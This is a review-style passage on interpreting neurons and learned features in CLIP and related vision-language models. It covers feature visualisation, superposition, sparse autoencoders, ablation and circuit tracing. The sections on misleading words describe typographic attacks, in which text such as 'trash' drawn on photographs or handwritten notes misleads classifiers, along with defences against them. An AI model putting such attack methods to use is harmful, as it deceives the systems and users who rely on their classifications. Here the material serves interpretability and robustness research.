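Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between their theory and the experiments in which people used synthetic images to predict a neuron's response and did better than chance. They point out that participants had an easier task because they chose between photographs that drew extreme responses from the neuron. The way people interpret the images may also happen to suit the neurons tested. But for each such neuron, there could be another with the same extremes for which that interpretation fails, and there is no known way to tell in advance which kind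 a neuron is.

That reconciliation is sound, but it leaves the practical question open. People's success suggests that trained neurons often respond as humans guess when the photographs are extreme, but that success largely disappeared with less extreme photographs. It therefore gives little reason to assume that a synthetic image is a good guide to a neuron's moderate activations.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether neurons that behave more simply are easier for people to understand. They took 84 InceptionV1 units that already had human scores, started a search from each of the 20 photographs that excited a unit most, and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have better human scores (the rank correlation between turning and score was −0.36).

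The correlation weakened when they included more steps. Another measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and since they looked at many path lengths, the strongest correlation may be partly due to chance.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise combining it with dataset examples and other methods. If a synthetic image seems to show fur, for example, a researcher could test whether the neuron responds to fur by measuring its response to new photographs of fur, of animals without fur and of furry objects.

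They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the layer-by-layer comparison. To get methods with stronger guarantees, they say researchers could either move away from maximising activations or build networks whose neurons have to obey known limits, such as being closer to linear. Building new networks would not help with existing models such as CLIP, unless someone could show that their neurons already obey such limits.

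## Neurons with several meanings, and learned features as a replacement

The input that most excites a neuron is an even poorer guide when the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 CLIP neurons and placed nine in this group. Many researchers now avoid such neurons by studying learned features, each of which is a direction across many neurons.

### Several facets or several meanings

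*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that fire for many unrelated features. The Spider-Man neuron is not polysemantic in this sense, because the photographs, comics and written words it responds to are all facets of one subject.

Two inputs that seem unrelated may share something nobody has noticed. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for both cars and the heads of cats. Headlights look a little like eyes, so the neuron might have a single meaning and just detect pairs of shiny round things. This is hard to settle with photographs, because a photograph of a cat's head shows the whiskers whether or not the neuron responds to them.

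Feature visualisation helped Goh and colleagues interpret this neuron. They report that the optimised images showed a complete cat's head, including whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers would be unlikely to appear if the neuron detected only shiny round things, so they concluded that it detects "cat or car". The inference is reasonable, although optimisation can also add details unrelated to the neuron. A more direct check would be to paint out the whiskers in photographs of cats and see whether the activation falls.

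### Conjoined neurons

Goh and colleagues describe suspicious links between the meanings of many of CLIP's polysemantic neurons. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The words for each neuron's meanings are spelled partly alike ("actor" is one letter away from the end of "velociraptor"), but each meaning also covers inputs that the others don't. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined".

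They suggest three explanations. The neurons may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The model may still confuse the words in some pictures, for example when the lettering is very large. Or sharing a neuron between words that look alike may be an efficient way to store many concepts.

Goh and colleagues also warn that the links could be coincidences, since each concept has many facets that might happen to overlap with another's. If 18% of the neurons in this layer of RN50x4 are polysemantic, there are about 460 of them. Even if only one in 100 of those had meanings with similar spellings by chance, four or five neurons would look conjoined. Shuffling the meanings among the neurons and counting the similar spellings would test this, but they don't report such a test.

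### Three features in two neurons

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent cars, cats and boats. It could give each subject its own pattern of activations:

| Picture shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
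| Car | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| Boat | −0.97 | 0.26 |

The three rows are directions 120° apart. A later neuron can detect a cat by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with the cat row and applying a ReLU. The dot product is 1 for a picture of a cat and −0.5 for a picture of a car or a boat, and the ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. The two neurons can therefore represent three subjects without error, as long as only one appears at a time.

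If a car and a cat appear together, their patterns add up to (0.97, −0.26), and the later neurons for cars and cats each get only 0.5. If all three subjects appear, the patterns cancel completely. Sharing neurons causes this interference, which is low when each subject is rare.

A researcher who looks for the photographs that most excite each of the two neurons will find cars both times and may label both neurons "car", even though the layer represents cats and boats just as well. A cat produces a weak positive value in one neuron and a strong negative value in the other, so neither neuron's preferred input reveals that pattern. A synthetic image could also be misleading, because a mixture of car and cat raises neuron 1 to 0.97, higher than either a car or a cat does alone.

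In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

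The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

### Looking for superposition in CLIP

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for superposition in the feed-forward (MLP) layers of a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-L/14. They made 500 images, each with one to five coloured shapes, and recorded the activity of 24,576 units. For each unit, they took the 30 images that excited it most and counted how often each of 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five positions) appeared. They called a unit selective if a few features accounted for most of the count.

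Some selective units still responded to more than one feature. One unit fired for circles and squares but not for a triangle. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues treat this as proof of superposition, but circles and squares may have something in common, as headlights and eyes do.

The choice of units is a further problem because they are the outputs of linear layers, with no ReLU or similar function acting on each one. Elhage and colleagues argue that such functions encourage features to line up with single units. Without one, we would expect mixed units even in a network with enough units for every feature to have its own, so finding them is weak evidence of superposition.

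Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also report that pairs of features with more superposition lie closer together in CLIP's output and are easier to confuse. They call the correlation weak, and their measure of superposition doesn't distinguish units that respond to both features from units that respond to only one. It adds both features' shares of the counts over the 1,000 most selective units, so 500 units that respond only to circles and 500 that respond only to squares would score the same as 1,000 units that respond equally to both.

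### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions across many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Let *v* be the list of activations for one image. The autoencoder computes

*a* = ReLU(*W*₁(*v* − *b*)) and then *v̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*

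The list *a* has one number per learned feature, and is usually several times as long as *v*. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction, and *b* is a learned constant. Training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to minimise

‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features, with *λ* setting the balance.

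Suppose the autoencoder has learned the directions for car, cat and boat from the two-neuron example. It can describe a picture of a cat as (0, 1, 0), meaning one unit of cat. The description (1, 2, 1) reconstructs the same activations, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But its penalty is 4*λ* instead of *λ*, so training favours (0, 1, 0).

The TopK variant drops the penalty and instead keeps only the *K* largest entries of *a* for each input, setting the others to zero. Another variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can use more features than others.

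### How much clearer the features are

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-L/14, using ImageNet photographs and an average of 20 active features per image. To measure whether a unit has a single meaning, they averaged the similarity of all pairs of images, using a separate image model to compare the images. They rescaled the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and weighted each pair by the product of its two activations, so a pair with activations of 1 and 1 counts ten times as much as a pair with 1 and 0.1.

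The table gives scores for the last layer, using a type of autoencoder whose first few features also have to give a rough reconstruction on their own:

| Units | Best unit, DINOv2 as judge | Average, DINOv2 as judge | Average, CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Learned features, same number | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 4 times as many | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 16 times as many | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
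| 64 times as many | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The best scores improve greatly, but the averages rise much less and fall again for the largest dictionaries. A feature that fires for only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, so the best score is a poor guide to typical features.

The original units are also a weak baseline. When DINOv2 is used to measure image similarity, they all score almost the same. This is probably because their activations are spread around a middle value, so after rescaling most images get a weight near one half. The score then approaches the similarity of two random photographs, whatever the unit's strongest inputs are. These units are also entries in CLIP's output vector, with no ReLU, whereas Goh and colleagues studied convolutional neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learned features are clearer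 than those neurons.

However, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. With as many features as original units, it captured 67% of the variance in the activations. Allowing 50 active features raised this to 75%, and allowing only one reduced it to 31%. Stricter limits did give clearer features.

Pach and colleagues checked their score with 71 people, who compared 1,000 pairs of units and chose the unit in each pair whose images looked more focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs, and for over 90% when the scores differed most. But people saw only the 16 images that excited each unit most, so the test doesn't cover weaker activations.

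Researchers usually label learned features from their strongest inputs too, as participants did in the study by Colin and colleagues. Two learned features, like two neurons, can share their extremes and differ everywhere in between. TopK reduces this problem a little by setting many weak activations to zero, but interpreting the remaining ones still requires sampling the feature's whole range.

### Different features from different training runs

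If autoencoders listed the features a network really uses, two trained on the same activations in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights, should learn largely the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the two autoencoders' features to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

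Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some unmatched features are meaningful, although on average they are harder to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well when it would fire. The closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to something different. A researcher with only one autoencoder could therefore miss meaningful features.

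Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the penalty on *a* were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the instability may do less harm than one would expect from these percentages. The features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often find the same small group of dimensions but divide it up differently, as two maps can cover the same area with grids at different angles. Researchers can therefore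 still study the group as a whole, but a label for a single unstable feature depends on the run that produced that feature.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained new CLIP models to produce sparse outputs instead of analysing a finished model. They lengthened the output vectors from 768 entries to 55,296 and applied a ReLU to every entry. In their sparser model, fewer than 1% of the entries are active for a typical image.

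On six ImageNet-style tests, the sparser model averaged 75.1% accuracy, the same as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It was worse at matching photographs to captions, ranking the right caption first 57.0% of the time, against 62.7% for the ordinary model. The longer output also makes the image encoder 14% larger.

Because images and captions share the same 55,296 entries, a researcher can name a feature by finding the words that excite it most through the text side. Qin and colleagues compared each feature's top words, from a list of 98,619, with its top images, from a set of 80,000. They report that the two match closely for most features, but don't say for how many. One feature's top images show British money, buildings and food, while its top words are mainly names of cities. The researchers sensibly call it "British", but someone who saw only the words might have called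 it "UK cities".

To compare their features with those of autoencoders, they measured the average similarity among all the images that activate a feature, however weakly, which covers much more of the range of activations than the top images do. On a sample of internet images, the sparser model scored 0.557 and an existing CLIP autoencoder 0.509, against a baseline of 0.422 for the image collection. However, that autoencoder came from a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, so the difference may not be due to the training method.

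Most features in the sparser model respond to both images and text. But Qin and colleagues cite work by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which most features of autoencoders trained on CLIP's shared image and text vectors responded only to images or only to text.

Qin and colleagues also saved the model at five points in training and followed how its features changed. One feature first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and ended up responding to both rose hips and dog roses. Another responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and later to David Beckham.

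The first case shows that a feature can keep part of an earlier meaning, as Goh and colleagues suggested for conjoined neurons. But rose hips are the fruit of the dog rose, so the two meanings are related, unlike actors and velociraptors. Qin and colleagues caution that findings about their sparse models don't apply directly to existing CLIP models.

### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

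*DUNE* divides an existing neuron into subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original pre-activation. It collects the image patches that excite the neuron most. For each patch, it multiplies every activation in the previous layer by its weight to find how much each earlier unit contributed. It then groups patches with similar contributions and builds one subunit for each group.

Take an imaginary neuron that receives whiskers with weight 3, chrome with weight 3 and roundness with weight 1. For a round-faced cat, the contributions are (3, 0, 1), and for a car with round headlights they are (0, 3, 1). DUNE would find two groups. The cat subunit gets the whole whisker weight, the car subunit gets the whole chrome weight, and they share the roundness weight equally:

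| | Cat subunit, weights (3, 0, 0.5) | Car subunit, weights (0, 3, 0.5) | Original neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Car | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

If the neuron responded only to roundness, the contributions would be the same for both pictures and DUNE would have no basis for splitting it. The method is therefore another way to tell whether a neuron has two meanings or responds to one shared property, without relying on how an optimised image looks. It could be useful for CLIP's conjoined neurons, but the main experiments used DINOv2, which is trained on images alone.

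In those experiments, DUNE and the autoencoders produced eight times as many units as the original layer. One score measured how similar a unit's top images were, and another measured how well a single concept predicted the unit's activations across the whole image collection. The last column gives accuracy at classifying photographs after replacing the layer's activations with each method's reconstruction:

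| Method | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE's lead is clear for top images but small for prediction across the whole range. On a third measure, in which AI models judged the top images, DUNE came second to an older method, semi-NMF. Even a random division of the weights would add up to the original neuron, so DUNE's unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that the subunits are meaningful.

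DUNE's subunits were also more consistent across three runs than the features of any autoencoder tested, with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the best autoencoder. But the autoencoders started from different random weights in each run, while DUNE has no random starting weights.

In a test with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers in text, the researchers suppressed the subunits most responsible for a "yes" to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" When the methods removed the target from captions equally often, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other things mentioned than suppressing original neurons or autoencoder features did.

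DUNE treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. This is likely if a feature is spread over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. The subunits also produce many weak and negative values, which makes them less tidy than an autoencoder's features. DUNE finds its groups among the strongest activations, so it can miss a meaning that appears only at moderate activations, such as the response to people in CLIP's East Africa neuron. To avoid this, the researcher must collect enough patches to include the moderate activations.

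## Whether neurons act on the output as their preferred inputs suggest

A neuron's effect on the output depends on the weights that come after it, so its preferred inputs don't show what that effect is. Two neurons can both respond most strongly to whiskers, while one raises the score for "cat" and the other lowers it. The most direct way to find a neuron's effect is to intervene, by changing its activation and comparing the output before and after.

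An intervention can raise a neuron's activation or remove it. Removal, called ablation, usually means replacing the activation with zero or with its average over many images. Raising the activation tests whether the neuron can affect the output, while ablation tests whether the network depends on the neuron for a given image. The network may not depend on it if other neurons carry the same information.

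### Raising a neuron on a blank image

Goh and colleagues intervened in this way in the blank-image test they used to check their caption search. Raising an emotion neuron's activation raised the score for the matching word, so these neurons can shift the output in the expected direction.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers picked each neuron for its large estimated weight on that word. A stricter test would pick neurons by their preferred inputs alone and then check which words they promote most. A blank image also gives the other neurons little to respond to, so the experiment doesn't show how much one emotion neuron affects the output for an ordinary photograph.

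### Misleading words on pictures

The study's other test changed the picture instead of the neuron. Alec Radford proposed it after the team discovered that CLIP was using written text to classify images. The researchers first stuck wrong labels on household objects. To measure how often added text changed the classification, they then drew a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the altered photographs with a linear probe on RN50x4 and counted a success when the probe ranked the word's target category first. Photographs that the probe had already put in that category did not count.

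| Text drawn on the picture | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Without the added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. One neuron responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Another responds to waste containers, necklaces and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". These preferred inputs correctly suggested which text would push the CLIP classifier towards which category. None of the three texts is the name of its category, so the classifier wasn't simply matching spellings. ("Shark" came from a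 search through short category names.) But the researchers don't report how many promising neurons led to text that failed.

The success rates support the claim that CLIP represents words with some of the same features that it uses for objects. They don't show which neurons cause the effect, because drawing a word on a picture changes many activations at once. For example, one neuron might fire for both bins and the word "trash", and a second only for the word. Suppose drawing "trash" on a photograph of a dog raises the first by 2 and the second by 10. If both have a weight of 1 on "waste container", the score for that label rises by 12, and only a sixth of the increase comes from the neuron that also detects bins. Setting each neuron to zero in turn, with the word still in place, would measure their separate effects: the score would fall by 2 for the first and by 10 for the second.

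Goh and colleagues don't report such an ablation. They state that these attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

### The same weakness in models from 2025

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they made copies in which a patch of the note's own colour hid the word.

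| Model | Correct, word hidden | Correct, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
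| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's two CLIP models did worse than guessing, which means they usually classified the image by the word rather than the object. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. Training data made a large difference. With the word visible, OpenAI's standard ViT-L/14 scored 40.1%, while a model with the same architecture trained on a different image collection scored 74.7%.

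The lower rows of the table show models that answer in text. Both LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder from the second row, yet the larger one gets most of the photographs right. The encoder's activations must therefore still contain enough information to tell the object from the word, and the answer depends on how the language model uses that information. A neuron in the encoder that responds to both bins and "trash" doesn't determine what the whole system will answer. Larger models aren't always more accurate, though, since Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the test doesn't show how far the problem persists in later ones.

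### Which parts carry the word

*Dyslexify* (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP's vision transformers that carry written words to the output. A vision transformer collects information for its output in an extra vector called the class token. Attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy information from the image patches into this token. *Dyslexify* used linear probes to measure how easily the word could be read from the class token after each layer. Attention layers seemed to add this information, while the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, seemed to remove or obscure it. The paper's defence against misleading words in images therefore ablates selected attention heads and leaves the neurons alone.

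Neurons may still play a part in reading. A neuron can help recognise a word at the patch where it appears, and a head can then move the result to the class token. Someone probing the class token would attribute the recognition to the head. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) adds that the search for heads in *Dyslexify*, which relies on attention weights, gets noisier in deeper models. Its own method splits each head's output into sparse features and estimates their causal effect.

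One intervention on neurons did stop most of the attacks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) studies "register neurons", a small group that gives a few patches unusually long vectors. By changing about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons, the researchers moved these vectors onto the patches that contained text. This worked about as well as covering the text in the picture itself, which cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.6%.

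The intervention uses register neurons to mask whatever is at the chosen patches, and it would presumably hide an object as well as it hides a word, so its effect doesn't show that these neurons detect words. A large effect shows that a neuron can influence the output, but how it does so still has to be worked out.

### Describing neurons by what they add to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues describe neurons in CLIP's vision transformers by their effects instead of their preferred inputs. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running vector for every patch and for the class token. A neuron with activation *p* at a patch adds *p* times a fixed direction *w* to that patch's vector. This contribution can reach the output in several ways.

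A neuron can affect the output directly, through its contribution to the class token. In CLIP, this contribution is nearly the same for every image, so we learn little from it. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average and measuring the total change in the output can understate the neuron's effect, because many neurons store the same information and later parts of the network can make up for the loss.

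Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculate a "second-order effect", which goes from the neuron through any later attention head and then directly to the output:

*φ* = Σₕ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *a*ₕᵢ *M*ₕ*w*

Here *p*ᵢ is the neuron's activation at patch *i*, and *a*ₕᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch in head *h*. *M*ₕ is a fixed matrix that maps *w* through the head to the output. The effect is a vector in the space where CLIP compares images with captions.

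An activation affects the output only if a later head attends to the patch where it occurs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at a patch with an attention weight of 0.01, and an activation of 2 at a patch with a weight of 0.5. For that head, the first patch contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 1. A search for preferred inputs would favour whatever is at the first patch, although the second has ten times the effect.

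In ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with 12 layers, the effects were largest in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Its effects pointed in roughly the same direction across images, so the researchers could replace them with a single direction, scaled for each image, and lose hardly any accuracy on ImageNet.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of ablating all the neurons in layer 9. When they replaced the activations with averages and let the later layers respond, accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they replaced only the second-order effects, it fell to 29.6%. They see this as an advantage of the second method, because it reveals contributions that the network's self-repair would hide. But the first figure is closer to what happens when the neurons stop working. The second-order effect measures what a neuron contributes while everything else stays fixed,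 which can be much more than the network would lose without it.

One study put each neuron's direction into words by approximating it with a weighted sum of text vectors. The texts came from a pool of up to 30,000 common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions. With 128 texts per neuron, the model came close to its original accuracy. For one neuron, the words with the largest weights were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effects showed cars and boats. Unlike a list of preferred inputs, the sum can also include texts that the neuron pushes the output away from, which have negative weights.

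The researchers tested the descriptions by using them to fool CLIP. To get pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, they looked for words in the descriptions of neurons that favour "deer" over "dog". A language model wrote scenes that combined these words with a dog, and an image generator drew them. An average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP. The average was 3.3 for pictures made with words that CLIP's text encoder alone linked to the difference between the categories, and 0.3 for pictures made with words from random neurons. The neuron descriptions gave averages between 5.3 and 8.0 for the other four pairs of categories, and for birds and frogs the advantage over the text encoder's words was within the variation between runs. Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, but the descriptions predicted some mistakes that the words' meanings would not.

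There is also evidence that a neuron's effects often match the inputs that excite it. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 200 neurons whose directions were most strongly linked to a category name and averaged the maps of where they fired. The averaged maps correctly labelled 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on attention heads.

Like preferred inputs, the descriptions still rely on extreme cases. The researchers calculated each neuron's direction from the images on which it had its largest effects, so the words may not fit its weaker effects. The calculation also ignores how a neuron affects other neurons and where later heads attend.

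### One neuron, several effects

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar idea to ResNet versions of CLIP, the kind that Goh and colleagues studied. The last convolutional layer of these models feeds an attention step with several heads. Given the attention weights for an image, the output is a sum with one term for each neuron-head pair. Caption search had approximated the attention step with a fixed table, whereas the new method uses each image's own attention weights.

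The split matters because heads can use the same neuron differently. For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2. One head maps each unit of activation to (1, 0), which is evidence for "insect", and another maps it to (0, 1), which is evidence for "clothing". In a picture where the heads give the neuron's position weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the neuron's effect is (1.8, 0.2). In another picture, where the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the effect is (0.2, 1.8), although the activation is still 2.

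Bu and Gandelsman found that real neurons behave somewhat like this. The CLIP model RN50x16 classified 70.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy stayed at 70.7% when they limited each neuron-head pair to one direction, but fell to 66.9% when they limited each whole neuron to one. With four directions per neuron, it was 70.0%. A single label for a ResNet neuron therefore leaves out part of its effect, even if all its preferred inputs show the same thing.

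Most pairs have little effect on accuracy. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the same 20% of pairs for every image and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by about 5%. The top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 percentage points higher than the top 10% of neurons.

Descriptions based on a neuron's output can miss something that is obvious from the images on which it has its largest effects, or be harder to understand than the images. One neuron has its largest effects on pictures of butterflies, and its pair with head 21 has its largest effects on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The words that best match this pair's direction are "butterfly" and, with a negative weight, "roses". Neither refers to clothing, which the researchers noticed only by looking at the images. For another neuron, the images showed network routers, but the words for the whole neuron began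 with "kobe". The words for its pair with head 35 did include "routers".

The examples of such narrower meanings come from six neurons, which Bu and Gandelsman drew from a pool of 30 that each closely matched an English word. They used ChatGPT to pick out heads worth inspecting. They found several narrower meanings in all six neurons, but neurons that match no word might behave differently. Some neuron-head pairs still responded to unrelated things.

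### Tracing features in a model that answers in text

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) followed learned features through Gemma 3 4B, from the image to the words of the answer. They replaced each feed-forward layer in the language part of the model with a transcoder. To label a feature, they collected the image-text pairs that activated it most and looked for what they had in common.

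Features are easier to label when they fire on text than when they fire on images. If a feature fires on the word "planet", a researcher can read the word and its surroundings. But Gemma's image encoder starts with 4,096 patches and passes only 256 vectors, called image tokens, to the language model. Attention has already mixed information from across the picture, so an image token's position doesn't show what the token contains. Yang and colleagues combined attention weights from the encoder's last layers to estimate which parts of the picture each token drew on. They acknowledge that the resulting maps are hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region.

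When a general collection of 28,000 images didn't make a feature clear, the researchers added a few dozen images related to the picture under study. For a picture of a sea otter, they added 30 more images of sea otters. This made the features easier to interpret, but a feature that fires for wet fur in general can look like a sea otter feature to someone who examines mostly images of sea otters.

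The researchers then calculated how much each feature contributes to later ones. With the attention patterns held fixed, a feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight. The contributions form a graph from the image to the answer. The researchers simplified this graph by hand, grouping features with similar roles.

Some of these paths connect features in ways that their preferred inputs would not suggest. For a picture of Mars, features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. When shown a picture of a hand with six fingers, Gemma answered that there were five. Yang and colleagues traced the answer to a visual feature for hands that activates features for the number five. They found no feature for six, and the score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits. The label "hand" might describe that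 feature's preferred inputs well, but it wouldn't show that the feature helps to produce a wrong count.

To test a traced path, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". In the middle layers, they suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars and switched on features found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer then changed to match Earth. This is good evidence that the features, at least as a group, affect the answer as their labels suggest.

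The researchers ran the experiment on the version of Gemma with transcoders, which only approximates the original. They judged the changes by eye and worked with one model and a few hand-analysed examples. They also say that in tasks such as adding numbers in a picture, it's hard to tell features that carry out the calculation from features that represent its result.

### Amplifying features to change answers

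In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's answers by strengthening the features relevant to a question. They use "neurons" to mean features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled each feature based on the image regions that activated it most. The researchers sorted the features into 64 groups with similar labels.

When the model receives a question, a small added network selects relevant groups, such as "human" and "apparel" for a question about the players' shirts. NeuronEye finds the patches where these groups are most active and feeds a strengthened version of their features back into those patches. At a later layer, it weakens the strongest directions shared by the image tokens so that they don't mask weaker signals.

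On CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 78.5% to 81.6%. Most of the gain came from questions about distance, where accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.7%. With LLaVA 1.6 7B, accuracy rose by 12.1 points on spatial relations but fell by 8.3 points on counting.

Because NeuronEye adds trained parts to the model, better answers alone wouldn't show that the features or their labels matter. The researchers therefore ran versions of the method on Qwen with some parts changed:

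| Version | CV-Bench overall | Distance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| Added parts trained without the features | 76.5% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary activations instead of features, with late weakening | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Features in random groups, without late weakening | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Features grouped by label, without late weakening | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Full method | 81.6% | 85.7% |

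The fairest comparison is between the random groups and the label-based groups, since neither includes the late weakening. Sorting by label accounts for 7.4 points on distance questions. The labels came from preferred inputs, so preferred inputs must contain some information that helps choose which features to strengthen. But about a third of the full gain on distance appears without any learned features. The test acts on whole groups through trained connections, so the result could hold even if an individual label were wrong.

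NeuronEye's features came from questions about everyday images, and the method lowered Qwen's accuracy on a set of medical questions from 65.3% to 63.1%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the dictionary lacks medical concepts, in which case NeuronEye was strengthening features that had little to do with the questions.
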